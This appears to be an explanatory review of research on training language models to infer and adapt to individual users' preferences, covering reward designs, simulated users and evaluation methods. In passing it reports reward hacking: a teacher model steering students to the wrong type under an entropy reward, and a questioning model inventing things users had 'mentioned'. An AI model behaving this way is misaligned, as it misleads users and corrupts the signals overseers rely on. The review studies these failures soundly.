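CURIO's main rewards require knowing the user's true type. Wan and colleagues also tried a reward that doesn't, which is given for reducing entropy, a measure of how uncertain the belief is. With two types, a belief of 0.5 in each has an entropy of 1 bit. If the belief in the true type rises to 0.85, the entropy falls by 0.39 bits to 0.61. If it drops to 0.15 instead, the entropy falls by the same amount, so the model receives the same reward for leading the user model to the wrong conclusion.

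Models trained with this reward did very well on one type of student and badly on the other. In one conversation, the student had said they preferred stories, but the teacher kept insisting on hands-on activities. The researchers call this "controlling behavior". The model had learned to make every student look like a hands-on learner. Rewards based on the student's true type largely prevented this, because making a student look like the wrong type lowers the belief in the true one.

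The ordinary model learned a different shortcut. Its reward model scored conversations without information about the student's type, and the teacher settled on a style that the researchers call "role-playing video". Neither type of student had asked for this style, but it seemed to offer something to each type and earned a high score. This resembles the way a bland answer wins a vote among raters with different tastes.

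CURIO's results cover a narrow range of preferences. The teaching task had only two learning styles, whereas Tom and Ines differ in their patience and in the length, vocabulary and figures they prefer. The user model also has to assign probabilities to a list of user types, so someone has to draw up the list before training. The method assumes that a user's type stays fixed throughout the conversation.

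The version published at NeurIPS 2025 reports better generalisation to new users than ordinary multi-turn training. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary model memorising links between superficial details and strategies. For instance, it might learn to give a particular exercise plan to users who mention an office job, which fails when a new office worker needs something else. A model that has learned to ask about what distinguishes users can still help that person.

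### Making the model write down its guess

RLPA, from Zhao and colleagues, trains a model to infer a user's profile during a conversation and write it down. GPT-4o-mini plays simulated users, each with a profile of slots such as "occupation: accountant" or "hobby: hiking", and is instructed to reveal the profile gradually. After each message, the model being trained writes a response and its current estimate of the profile, and receives a reward for each.

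The profile reward compares the model's version with the true one:

profile reward = 2 × number of correct slots / (slots the model filled in + slots in the true profile)

Suppose Tom's true profile has five slots, and the model has filled in four, three of them correctly. The reward is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or about 0.67. A model that fills in only one slot, correctly, gets 2 × 1 / (1 + 5), or about 0.33. The reward therefore penalises leaving slots empty as well as filling them in wrongly.

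The response reward comes from a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, which judges whether the response fits the profile. It also checks whether the response is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative. The program multiplies these five yes-or-no judgements together, so a response that fails any one scores zero.

The judge compares the response with the profile the model has inferred, which may be wrong. If the model wrongly infers that Tom is a finance expert and writes him a terse answer full of jargon, the answer can still receive the response reward. The profile reward penalises this mistake, but like CURIO's main rewards, it depends on knowing the truth about the user.

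RLPA also rewards the model at every turn for the current accuracy of its user profile, which CURIO's designers found risky. In a conversation of fixed length, this usefully encourages the model to learn about the user early, because an accurate profile then earns reward on more turns. If the model could decide when the conversation ended, it would again have a reason to prolong it.

### How RLPA compares with prompting

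Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion weights, and tested it on simulated users whose details it hadn't seen. These users' profiles had either the same kinds of slot as in training (the familiar format) or new kinds (the unfamiliar format). The table gives the average score for how well responses fitted the user.

| Model and method | Familiar format | Unfamiliar format |
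|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no personalisation method | 7.97 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, five retrieved passages | 28.65 | 11.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-critique prompting | 52.43 | 7.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised fine-tuning | 44.32 | 24.38 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DPO | 45.27 | 27.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RLPA | 73.38 | 52.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique prompting | 69.19 | 35.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, self-critique prompting | 75.81 | 51.23 |
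| GPT-4o, self-critique prompting | 74.59 | 54.66 |

Self-critique prompting has a model check a draft against the information it has about the user and revise it. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains it to prefer the better response in each pair. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both use a fixed set of examples, so the model gets no information about how a user would have reacted to a different question.

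For the small model, RLPA was the best method, beating DPO by about 28 points in the familiar format and 25 in the unfamiliar one. Self-critique worked fairly well in the familiar format but hardly at all in the unfamiliar one, which suggests that a small model can't reliably follow an instruction to critique itself. RLPA's score also fell by about 20 points when the format changed, so some of what the model learned was specific to the kinds of profile it trained on.

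Larger models did about as well with a prompt. GPT-4o scored one or two points higher than RLPA in both formats. GPT-4o-mini, which had played the users and judged the responses during training, also matched the model it helped to train. On this evidence, reinforcement learning can give a small model a skill that a larger one already shows when prompted. The results don't show that training personalises better than prompting a strong model. A direct test would apply the same training to the larger model.

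RLPA's strongest result is that, in the unfamiliar format, the trained model adapted to the user faster during the conversation than the models it was compared with. Zhao and colleagues measured how quickly each model's responses improved from turn to turn. RLPA's normalised rate of improvement was 0.100, against 0.027 for GPT-4o, 0.020 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.054 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-4o did slightly better on average over the conversation. In the familiar format, Claude improved fastest, at 0.105, with RLPA at 0.090.

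### Teaching an agent which questions are worth asking

Every question takes the user some effort to answer, and neither CURIO nor RLPA counts that effort directly. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made it part of the reward. Their method, PPP, trains an agent to complete the task (productivity), ask good questions (proactivity) and communicate in the way the user prefers (personalisation).

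The researchers took software problems and difficult search questions that had precise descriptions, and had a language model rewrite each description to leave out details. The agent received the vague version. The simulated user, played by GPT-5-Nano, had the precise one and could answer questions from it. After each question the simulated user also classified the effort needed to answer:

- **Low effort:** the answer is in the precise description, so the user already had it in mind.
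- **Medium effort:** the user thinks about the question and can't answer it.
- **High effort:** the user would have to look something up, for example by reading through the code.

The total reward is

R = task score + question score + preference score

The question score is +0.05 if all the questions are low-effort. Otherwise, each medium-effort question lowers the score by 0.1 and each high-effort question lowers it by 0.5. The preference score is +0.05 if the agent fully respects the user's communication preference, and violations lower it.

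Suppose an agent has to find the parts of a program that need changing, and its task score is 0.6. It respects the user's preference, which adds 0.05, but it asks two easy questions and one that the user can't answer, which subtracts 0.1. Its reward is 0.6 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.55. If it had asked only the two easy questions, it would have received a second bonus of 0.05 instead of the penalty, for a reward of 0.70. If the third question had instead asked the user to search the code, the reward would have been 0.15. The agent therefore learns to do such work itself.

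### What PPP improved

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion weights, and compared it with untrained models and with versions trained without part of the reward. The table shows results for the software task. The question score is the percentage of sessions that took the user little effort. A session counts as a failure if the agent gets a vague task wrong without asking a question. The preference score covers only sessions in which the agent asked at least one question.

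| Model | Task | Questions | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained for the task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained without the question reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Trained without the preference reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| PPP, trained with all three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training for the task alone made the agent much better at the task and worse at respecting preferences. Training with PPP produced almost as high a task score and improved the question and preference scores. The gains were smaller on the search task, where the task score rose from 18.2 to 26.6, the question score from 37.6 to 47.7 and the preference score from 64.8 to 76.9. GPT-4.1, without this training, had a slightly higher preference score of 79.8. Averaged over all six measures, the PPP-trained model scored 62.0, compared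 with 45.3 before training and 40.4 for GPT-5.

The agent also learned when to ask. On software tasks, it asked at least one question in every session that began with a vague request, up from half before training, and still rarely asked when the request was precise. Questions the user couldn't answer increased at first and later fell, while easy questions kept increasing. Without the question reward, the agent asked for more and more help it didn't need.

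PPP uses a different kind of preference from CURIO and RLPA. Sun and colleagues defined 20, such as wanting very short questions, one question per turn, or no questions at all. They trained the agent on 12 and held back eight, including wanting questions only in Italian, without commas, or with a joke. The agent improved on the held-back preferences, which is good evidence that it learned more than how to satisfy the 12 it was trained on.

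However, an agent could hardly guess that a user wants questions without commas. Before training, the model almost always followed a preference for questions in JSON, a data format, that was held back from training, so the user must have stated it. When the researchers removed the preference reward, training reduced the model's score on this preference from about 1.0 to 0.3. PPP therefore shows that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to discover missing task details while respecting stated preferences about how to ask. It is weaker evidence that the agent can find out what Tom prefers when he hasn't mentioned it.

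### PPP with real users

Sun and colleagues also tested PPP with 33 people who had programming experience. Participants worked with an anonymous agent to fix a software problem, and could see the full description and the correct solution. They rated PPP 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. PPP solved 71 per cent of the problems, the untrained model 70 per cent and GPT-5 85 per cent. Since PPP solved barely more problems than the untrained model, its higher rating probably came from how it communicated.

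The trained agent asked questions in 98 per cent of sessions, compared with 35 per cent for the other agents, and participants judged the number of questions about right in 79 per cent of cases. Some complained that it asked too many questions, or generic ones, and that it repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, although the reward was meant to prevent this. The simulated user had evidently classified some questions as easy that people found hard.

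Sun and colleagues trained the agent only to find the relevant parts of a program, but the training also helped with the harder task of fixing the program from a vague request, where its success rate rose from 29 to about 36 per cent. On precise requests, which left little to ask about, the rate fell slightly, from 55.8 to about 53 per cent.

### Comparing each user with their own past scores

PPP adds its rewards together, which can distort training when some users give lower scores than others. Suppose responses to Ines usually score around 0.3 because she is hard to please, while responses to Tom usually score around 0.8. An algorithm that compares both users' scores with a common average will treat a good response to Ines as a failure and a poor response to Tom as a success.

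Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, propose PARPO, a version of GRPO that deals with this. It keeps the reward for general quality separate from the reward for fitting the user, calculates an advantage from each, and then combines the two. For the second reward, it keeps a running mean m and standard deviation s of the scores for each user, and compares a new score with

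baseline = the higher of the group mean and m − γs

where γ (gamma) sets how far below the user's usual score the baseline can fall. It then divides the difference by s.

Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.1 for Ines, and γ is 1, so the baseline can't fall below 0.2. The model makes four attempts, which score 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.18. Ordinary GRPO would reinforce the last one because its score is above the group's average of 0.135. PARPO gives it an advantage of (0.18 − 0.2) / 0.1 = −0.2, because even the best attempt was poor by Ines's standards.

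The full system also has a store of useful procedures from earlier tasks, and a reward model that learns from records of what users chose. The reward model gives more weight to choices of less popular items, to help separate a user's own interests from the tendency to choose what is popular. On ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants, a model with four billion parameters scored 0.771 with this system, compared with 0.741 for the best competing method and 0.713 for Claude Sonnet 4.

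Replacing PARPO with ordinary GRPO lowered the score to 0.723. Keeping the two rewards separate but removing the running averages gave 0.725, so nearly all of PARPO's benefit depended on comparing each user with their own past scores. Removing the store of procedures lowered the score more, to 0.701. In a small blind test, 15 human experts rated responses to 20 tasks. PARPO had the highest average rating, and its lead was largest in relevance to the user.

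The results were less convincing on a task built from merchant data from a large Chinese shopping site. The four-billion-weight model had a higher overall reward than GPT-4o, 0.811 against 0.726, but a lower score for matching the merchant's profile, 2.90 against 3.89. Its higher reward came from other qualities, such as relying on authentic data. The agent receives each user's profile at the start of a task, so PARPO trains a model to act on known preferences more than to discover unknown ones.

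### What changes when the users are real

After training, these models can adapt to Ines with their weights fixed, using the conversation, her profile or a memory. A developer could keep updating the weights from live use, but would need a different reward. CURIO's main rewards and RLPA's profile reward compare the model's conclusions with the truth about the user. Developers know that truth only because someone wrote the simulated user's profile, and they don't have that information about Ines.

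A live system would have to rely on what a user does, such as correcting an answer or choosing between two. Zhang and colleagues' reward model already learns from records of choices, which a shopping site collects anyway. Such records are harder to interpret than a hidden profile, since a user might accept a long answer because it suits them or because they have no time to ask for another. GRPO also needs scores for several attempts at the same request, but a user will normally read only one. A reward model would have to score the rest, and any mistake it made about the user's taste would then affect the language model's weights.

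## Learning how preferences vary across people, then inferring one person's

CURIO and RLPA train a model to recognise how users differ and, at the same time, to question them well. A developer can also separate these jobs. The system first learns from many people's data which preferences tend to go together. It then uses a new user's answers to work out which of those people the user resembles. Film and shopping recommendation systems have long used this method, called collaborative filtering.

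### What one answer reveals

Suppose half of an assistant's users are casual and half are formal. A chatty tone appeals to 80 per cent of casual users and 10 per cent of formal ones. The assistant asks Ines whether she wants a chatty tone, and she says no.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each type after this answer. It multiplies the type's previous probability by the chance that someone of that type would say no, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

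| Type | Probability before | Chance of saying no | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Formal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

One answer has raised the probability that Ines is a formal user from 50 to about 82 per cent. It also changes the forecast for preferences the assistant never asked about. Suppose 70 per cent of formal users and 20 per cent of casual users want technical terms. Before the question, the probability that Ines wanted them was 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 45 per cent. After her answer, it is 0.82 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 61 per cent. If Tom says yes to the same question, the probability that he is a casual user is 89 per cent, and the forecast for technical terms falls to 26 per cent.

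The forecast for Ines will still be wrong 39 per cent of the time. Asking her directly would give the answer, but inferring it takes no extra effort from her. Inference works only to the extent that preferences are correlated. If both types of user wanted technical terms equally often, her answer about tone would not help predict whether she wants them.

The same calculation can help the system choose which question to ask. With two equally likely types, the system's uncertainty about the user's type is 1 bit. Asking about tone leaves 0.68 bits if the user says no and 0.50 if the user says yes, an average of 0.60 when weighted by how likely each answer is. The expected reduction of 0.40 bits is the question's information gain. Asking about technical terms would gain only 0.19 bits, so the system should ask about tone first.

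A simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, asks about whichever preference is hardest to predict. If half the users of each type liked analogies, this rule would ask about analogies, because a 50 per cent forecast is the most uncertain. The answer would settle that preference but reveal nothing about the user's type.

### How CAPE applies this to real tasks

Bose and colleagues built CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation) on this principle. It works as follows:

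1. The developer collects complete preference profiles, which record what many people want from an answer on every criterion they care about.
2. A belief model learns from these profiles how the criteria go together.
3. When a new user brings a task, the system starts from what people typically want for that task.
4. It asks about one criterion. The user gives a level from 1 to 5 or expresses no strong preference, and the belief model updates its forecast for all the other criteria. The system does this five times.
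5. It passes the full forecast, including criteria it never asked about, to a frozen GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

The researchers tried a belief model with a fixed number of user types, as in the example above, but a Bayesian linear regression did better on every dataset. It forecasts the user's value for criterion c as

v = β · z + noise

Here z records which other criteria the user has answered and what the answers were, and β is a list of weights learned from the profiles. The model uses 15 criteria per task, so z has two entries for each of the other 14. Adding a constant term gives 29 weights per criterion. With about 400 criteria across all the tasks, the model has roughly 12,000 weights, compared with eight billion in the language models that CAPE was tested against. The model is Bayesian because it keeps a range of plausible values for each weight, which it uses to estimate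 how uncertain each forecast is.

None of these weights change for a new user. Only z does, as the answers come in.

### CAPE against reinforcement learning and the population average

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four sets of problems from PrefDisco, with 100 problems in each set and 50 simulated users per problem. They trained it on 80 per cent of the problems and tested it on the rest. Its competitors included three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model:

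- a frozen version with a prompt telling it to ask informative questions;
- CollabLLM, which its developers had trained to be more interactive in general;
- a version that the researchers trained with GRPO, using a reward for how well the final answer fitted the user.

They also included a population average baseline, which gives GPT-4.1 the typical preferences for the task without asking the user any questions. The table uses PrefDisco's normalised score, where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with the user's full list of preferences.

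| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Trained with GRPO | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Population average | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

The population average beat the GRPO model, which has eight billion weights and was trained to ask five questions, in every domain except mathematics. CAPE averaged 80.8 across the four domains, 12 points above the GRPO model but only about five above the population average. Most of CAPE's score therefore comes from knowing what people usually want, and the rest comes from its five questions.

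The GRPO model needed 2.5 times as many questions as CAPE to match its results in mathematics, and seven times as many in medicine. In the other two domains, the GRPO model's results after 15 questions still did not match CAPE's after one. But CAPE starts from the population's typical preferences, which in those two domains already gave better results than the GRPO model achieved with five questions.

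The low scores for prompting are weaker evidence against frozen models than they look, because the prompted model was small and had no information about the population. Its instructions also limited it to reporting preferences that the user had confirmed, so GPT-4.1 had to use neutral defaults for everything else. CAPE, by contrast, supplied a forecast for each criterion.

In CAPE, the learned links between preferences matter much more than the choice of question. When the researchers removed the links, results stayed near the population average however many questions the system asked. When they kept the links and picked questions at random, the score was within 0.01 of the best selection rule's score on a five-point scale. Five well-chosen questions worked as well as six random ones. Information gain did best only in the common sense domain, and versions of uncertainty sampling did best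 in the others, but these differences were no larger than the variation between repeated trials.

### Why the RL model asked everyone the same questions

A good questioner should base its next question on the user's previous answers. Bose and colleagues measured this as adaptivity, which is how often the next question differs when two users have had the same conversation so far and then give different answers to the same question.

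| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask | 17 per cent | 29 per cent | 29 per cent | 22 per cent |
| CollabLLM | 28 per cent | 44 per cent | 38 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Trained with GRPO | 21 per cent | 0 per cent | 28 per cent | 22 per cent |
| CAPE | 49 per cent | 39 per cent | 62 per cent | 43 per cent |

In mathematics, the GRPO model asked every user the same questions in the same order. In an example from the paper, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE and the GRPO model both begin by asking about conversational tone, which the first user loves and the second wants to avoid. CAPE then asks the first user about humour and the second about formal definitions, and finds all three of each user's preferences. The GRPO model asks both users about academic citations, which neither cares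 about, and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

The reward explains much of this behaviour. GRPO gives one score for the whole conversation, and a fixed set of questions can score fairly well on average. With 20 criteria, there are about 1.9 million ways to ask five questions in order, and the model has only these scores to learn from. CAPE's belief model instead gets a separate label for every criterion in every profile. Bose and colleagues argue that the data needed for reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the number of questions, while the data needed for the belief model doesn't depend on how many questions are asked.

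Their argument concerns rewards that arrive only at the end. CURIO addresses this problem by giving a reward after every turn, but the researchers did not compare CAPE with it. They suggest a fairer test in which reinforcement learning chooses the questions, and CAPE's belief model supplies the forecasts and a reward for each question.

Another version of the RL model was trained with a more cooperative simulated user, which added a sentence or two to each answer. This model learned to claim that the user had said things they hadn't. In a medical task it opened with "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference", although the user had mentioned no such thing, and it began its other four questions in much the same way. The simulated user accepted these claims, so training never penalised them, but a real user would probably find them baffling.

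High adaptivity doesn't guarantee good questions either. CollabLLM changed its questions more often than CAPE in mathematics, but it moved between generic topics such as the user's background and learning style, and its answers fitted users poorly. A system that chose questions at random would score very highly on adaptivity while ignoring every user reply. In two domains, CAPE's selection rule includes some randomness, which may account for part of its adaptivity there.

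### What CAPE needs before it can start

Someone has to supply the list of criteria, and the belief model can learn about a criterion only from profiles that include it. If Tom wants his mortgage explained through football and football isn't on the list, CAPE cannot learn this preference. Its questions also refer to criteria by name and level, and Bose and colleagues leave open-ended questions in ordinary language to future work.

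Complete profiles are easy to generate for simulated users, but to build them for real people, a company would have to ask about every relevant criterion. Real people may also answer inconsistently or change their minds, which the simulated users did not do. The learned links could also reproduce stereotypes. If the profiles came from a population in which most older users wanted simple language, an older engineer might have to correct the system before getting a technical answer.

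CAPE was trained and tested on different problems, but the same simulated person could appear in both sets. The test therefore measures how well CAPE handles new tasks, and is weaker evidence of how well it handles users it never saw in training.

### Learning to summarise what predicts a user's choices

CAPE represents a user as a list of numbers. PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization) instead trains a model to write a short text about the user from their past choices. In *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that a model without this training tends to summarise the topics of a user's conversations. For Tom, it might write "asked about mortgages and train times", which doesn't help predict how he would like a recipe explained.

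PLUS trains two models together:

1. A summariser reads a user's past choices between responses and writes a summary.
2. A reward model reads the summary and scores two new responses, one of which the user preferred.
3. The summariser receives a reward that rises with the probability the reward model gave to the user's actual choice.
4. The reward model also learns from the choice, so that it makes better use of the next summary.

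The reward is log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, and σ turns their difference into a probability. If a summary leaves the scores equal, the probability is 0.5 and the reward is −0.69. If it leads the reward model to score Tom's preferred answer one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the reward is −0.31. Training on this reward therefore leads summaries to include whatever helps predict choices.

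An earlier system, *RLPF* (2024), also rewarded summaries for helping a model predict what a user does next, but it kept that model frozen. PLUS trains its predictor along with the summariser, which lets each adjust to the other but makes the training target less stable.

The version published at ICLR 2026, *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, reports that with new users and conversation topics, PLUS did 25 per cent better than the best existing personalised reward model. Its accuracy was 11 to 77 per cent higher than a standard reward model's. The first version reported gains of 3 to 10 per cent on two datasets, so the size of the advantage evidently depends on the data and the comparison.

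The summaries also work with models that a developer can't train. With a PLUS summary, GPT-4o's responses won 72 per cent of comparisons with its default responses. The default responses used no information about the user, though, so this result doesn't show how much better a trained summary is than an ordinary one or the raw history.

### Reward models that need only a few choices

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), the method in *One Adapts to Any*, limits overfitting by leaving very little to learn about each person. It scores a response x as

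r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x)

The functions φ₁ and φ₂ are the same for everybody, and only the two weights differ between users. As in Meta-LoRA, meta-learning finds a common starting point, here for the two weights, while also training the shared functions. One small adjustment then fits the weights to a new user's choices. Users whose choices remain hard to predict after this adjustment count for more during training, which reduces the risk of poor predictions for people with unusual tastes.

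The researchers tested MRM on two datasets of choices made by real people. They trained on half the users and treated the other half as new users. They used some of each new user's choices for the adjustment and others for the test. The first dataset, PRISM, has 1,287 people with about six conversations each. The second has 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 choices from each new user. The table shows how often each method predicted a new user's preferred response.

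| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 64.2 per cent | 67.8 per cent |
| VPL, which turns past choices into a list of numbers | 64.0 per cent | 67.7 per cent |
| LoRe, which learns each user's weights separately | 63.1 per cent | 68.6 per cent |
| MRM, built on an older general reward model | 64.9 per cent | 69.0 per cent |
| MRM, built on a newer one | 65.2 per cent | 69.6 per cent |

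MRM did best, but its lead over a baseline given no information about the individual was at most one percentage point on PRISM and two on the Reddit data. Part of that lead came from the newer underlying model. VPL and LoRe did slightly worse than the baseline on PRISM. With about three conversations from each new user, there may be little to learn.

For the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, MRM's accuracy was about 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Giving extra weight to difficult users during training had raised it by less than a point. Some of these low scores may be due to chance, because the test was short. The experiments tested only how well MRM predicted choices, so they don't show whether a gain of one point would produce noticeably better answers.

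### Training the assistant itself on many users' choices

FSPO (few-shot preference optimisation) applies meta-learning to the model that writes the answers. In each training example, the model sees several of one user's choices, followed by a new question with two possible answers. Training makes the answer that this user preferred more likely. Because the examples come from different users, the model has to learn to infer preferences from choices rather than memorise one set of tastes. After training, the weights stay fixed and a real user's choices go into the prompt.

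In principle, a few choices can distinguish many people. Four choices, each between two answers, have 16 possible outcomes, and eight have 256. The model can also write a description of the user before answering, an optional step it learns by having its descriptions compared with the true ones.

For *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated over a million choices by simulated users as training data. At first, many of the users' descriptions were too vague to determine their choices. If a description didn't cover food, for example, the same user might prefer a vegan recipe in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers had a model add details until each user's choices were consistent. They also replaced data in which users disagreed too much, so that what the model being trained learned from one user would help with others. Real users' preferences may be less consistent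 and overlap less.

They trained a model with three billion weights and tested it on questions and simulated users that weren't in its training data. The table shows how often a judge preferred each method's answers to those of the untrained model.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, with the user's choices in the prompt | 63.2 per cent |
| Trained on everyone's choices, without personalisation | 72.4 per cent |
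| FSPO | 82.6 per cent |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3 per cent |
| Untrained model, given the true description | 90.9 per cent |

Training on everyone's choices without personalisation again did well, achieving about two-thirds of FSPO's gain over the untrained model. FSPO scored ten points higher, and that difference is better evidence than its total gain that the model learned to use an individual's choices. When the model first wrote a description of the user, it did almost as well as a model given the true facts about the user.

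A study tested FSPO with 50 real people, who each made some choices and then compared answers to 11 new questions. FSPO won 68 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model and 72 per cent with a model trained to imitate varied answers, so training on simulated users can produce answers that real people like. But the study left out the strongest alternative from the earlier test, the model trained on everyone's choices. The improvement could therefore come partly from answers that suit most people better, rather than from fitting each person's preferences.

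*Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (Lau, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method, the Preference Pretrained Transformer, which also trains one model on histories of feedback and then lets it adapt without changing its weights. They demonstrated it on a contextual bandit, a simplified problem in which a system repeatedly picks an option for a given situation and learns how good the pick was. It did better than existing methods with less computation, but this task is much simpler than writing answers.

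*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simple one-layer model can keep making wrong predictions about some new users even after seeing unlimited choices. The model averages a user's choices and converts the result into an estimate with one fixed formula, which cannot be right for everyone because averaging compresses strong preferences. Larger models may avoid this failure. The paper proposes also recording how long people take to choose, since a quick decision usually indicates a strong preference.

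### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

CAPE applies Bayes' rule in ordinary code, which requires a list of the preferences a user might have. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained language models to approximate the rule themselves, so that the models could use it where no such list exists.

In their main task, an assistant spent five rounds with each user, each time recommending one of three flights and then learning which one the user had chosen. Flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and there were 624 possible simulated users with different attitudes to these features. If someone picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the slowest, they may want to save money or like long journeys, and later choices help show which.

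The researchers wrote a program that solves this problem exactly. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and rules out those whose preferences don't fit the choices it has seen. They then trained language models on recommendations from one of two teachers. The oracle teacher always recommended the flight the user wanted. The Bayesian teacher recommended the program's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows how often one of these models, Gemma 2 with nine billion weights, picked the right option.

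| Version of Gemma 2 | Flights, after one choice | Flights, after five | Hotels, after five | Web shopping, after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37 per cent | 37 per cent | 37 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Oracle teacher | 50 per cent | 61 per cent | 53 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Bayesian teacher | 57 per cent | 76 per cent | 66 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Exact program | 58 per cent | 81 per cent | | |

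The untrained model learned nothing from the user's choices. The teacher that made mistakes worked better than the one that was always right, probably because its guesses depended only on what the assistant could know at that point. A correct recommendation in the first round gives the model an answer it has no way of working out.

Training on flights alone also helped with hotels and with shopping for real products described in ordinary text. The shopping result matters most for assistants, because nobody could easily write an exact program for that task. The results came out in the same order for two other small models, although for one of them the Bayesian teacher's advantage in shopping was only about three points.

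The researchers then replaced the simulated users with 500 people. The trained models improved from round to round, and those taught by the Bayesian teacher consistently did better than those taught by the oracle. But the untrained models did well from the beginning without learning anything about the individual. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes their default assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option, which is often right for real travellers. The trained models clearly beat the untrained ones in only some model families. Their advantage was much larger for participants whose choices were fully consistent with their stated preferences.

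Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined what the two kinds of training had changed inside Gemma 2 (*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, 2026). They used simple programs to read the model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activations. When they altered these activations to insert a different estimate, the model trained with the Bayesian teacher largely changed its recommendations to match. It scored 77 per cent on a test where chance is 50, while the model trained with the oracle teacher scored 52.

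They also used the exact formula to calculate the best recommendation from each model's estimate. This raised agreement with the exact program from 84 to 86 per cent for the first model and from 69 to 78 per cent for the second. The first model's own recommendations already reflected nearly all the information in its estimate of the user, so its remaining errors came mostly from the estimate. The second model's estimate contained more information than its recommendations reflected.

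### Combining learned knowledge with written rules

Most of these methods learn one part of personalisation and leave another to a hand-written rule, which makes it harder to separate heuristic methods from learned ones.

| Method | What it learns from many users | What people specify |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | How preferences go together | The criteria, Bayes' rule and how to choose questions |
| PLUS | What a summary should contain and how to score responses with it | That a text should represent the user |
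| MRM | Two scoring functions and a starting point for their weights | How to adjust the weights for a new user |
| FSPO | How to read a user's choices and answer accordingly | Which choices to collect and put in the prompt |
| Bayesian teaching | An approximation of Bayes' rule | The exact program that the model imitates |

CAPE and the GRPO model both used complete profiles of the same simulated population. CAPE, which used hand-written rules for asking questions and updating on the answers, did better with a tiny fraction of the weights. This suggests that the benefit came from learning how people differ. A developer with good data about users could therefore improve a hosted model considerably without training it.

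A frozen model would also be a stronger baseline if it had that data. Its prompt could list what most users want for a task and include patterns such as that people who dislike a chatty tone often want precise definitions. Bose and colleagues did not test such a prompt, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit came from training and how much from having information about the population.

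## Testing whether a method works for new users

A personalisation method can beat a generic answer without learning anything about the individual. In the CAPE experiments, answers based on the population average scored far above generic ones without users being asked any questions, and Meta-LoRA improved answers for people with no history. To test whether a method will work for a new user like Tom, a tester has to decide what will be new in the test, which controls to run, and who will judge the answers.

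### Choosing what is new

Suppose a developer has conversations from 1,000 users. The easiest test is to train the system on most of each user's requests and evaluate it on the rest. This shows whether what the system learned from some of a user's requests helps with their others, which is the right test for a stored profile or a per-user adapter. However, a system could pass by memorising each user, so a good score doesn't show how well it would work for someone new.

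*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 530 people. One of the models had learned a separate list of numbers for each person from ratings that person had given two years earlier. The model uses one generic list for anyone else, so it would treat all new users identically.

To test a method on new users, the developer has to set aside all the data from some people before making any design choices. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used 40 people for training, 30 for choosing between versions and 200 for the final test, with no overlap. Passing this test shows that a method can adapt to new people who resemble its training users. With simulated users the resemblance can be very close, as in PersonaMem-v2, where one procedure generated the users for both training and testing.

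New kinds of preference are a harder test. If the training users differed only in the length and tone they liked, a model may have learned only to ask about length and tone. The tester can leave another kind of preference out of training, such as a liking for football comparisons, and see whether the model discovers it. RLPA's score fell by about 20 points when user profiles contained unfamiliar kinds of field.

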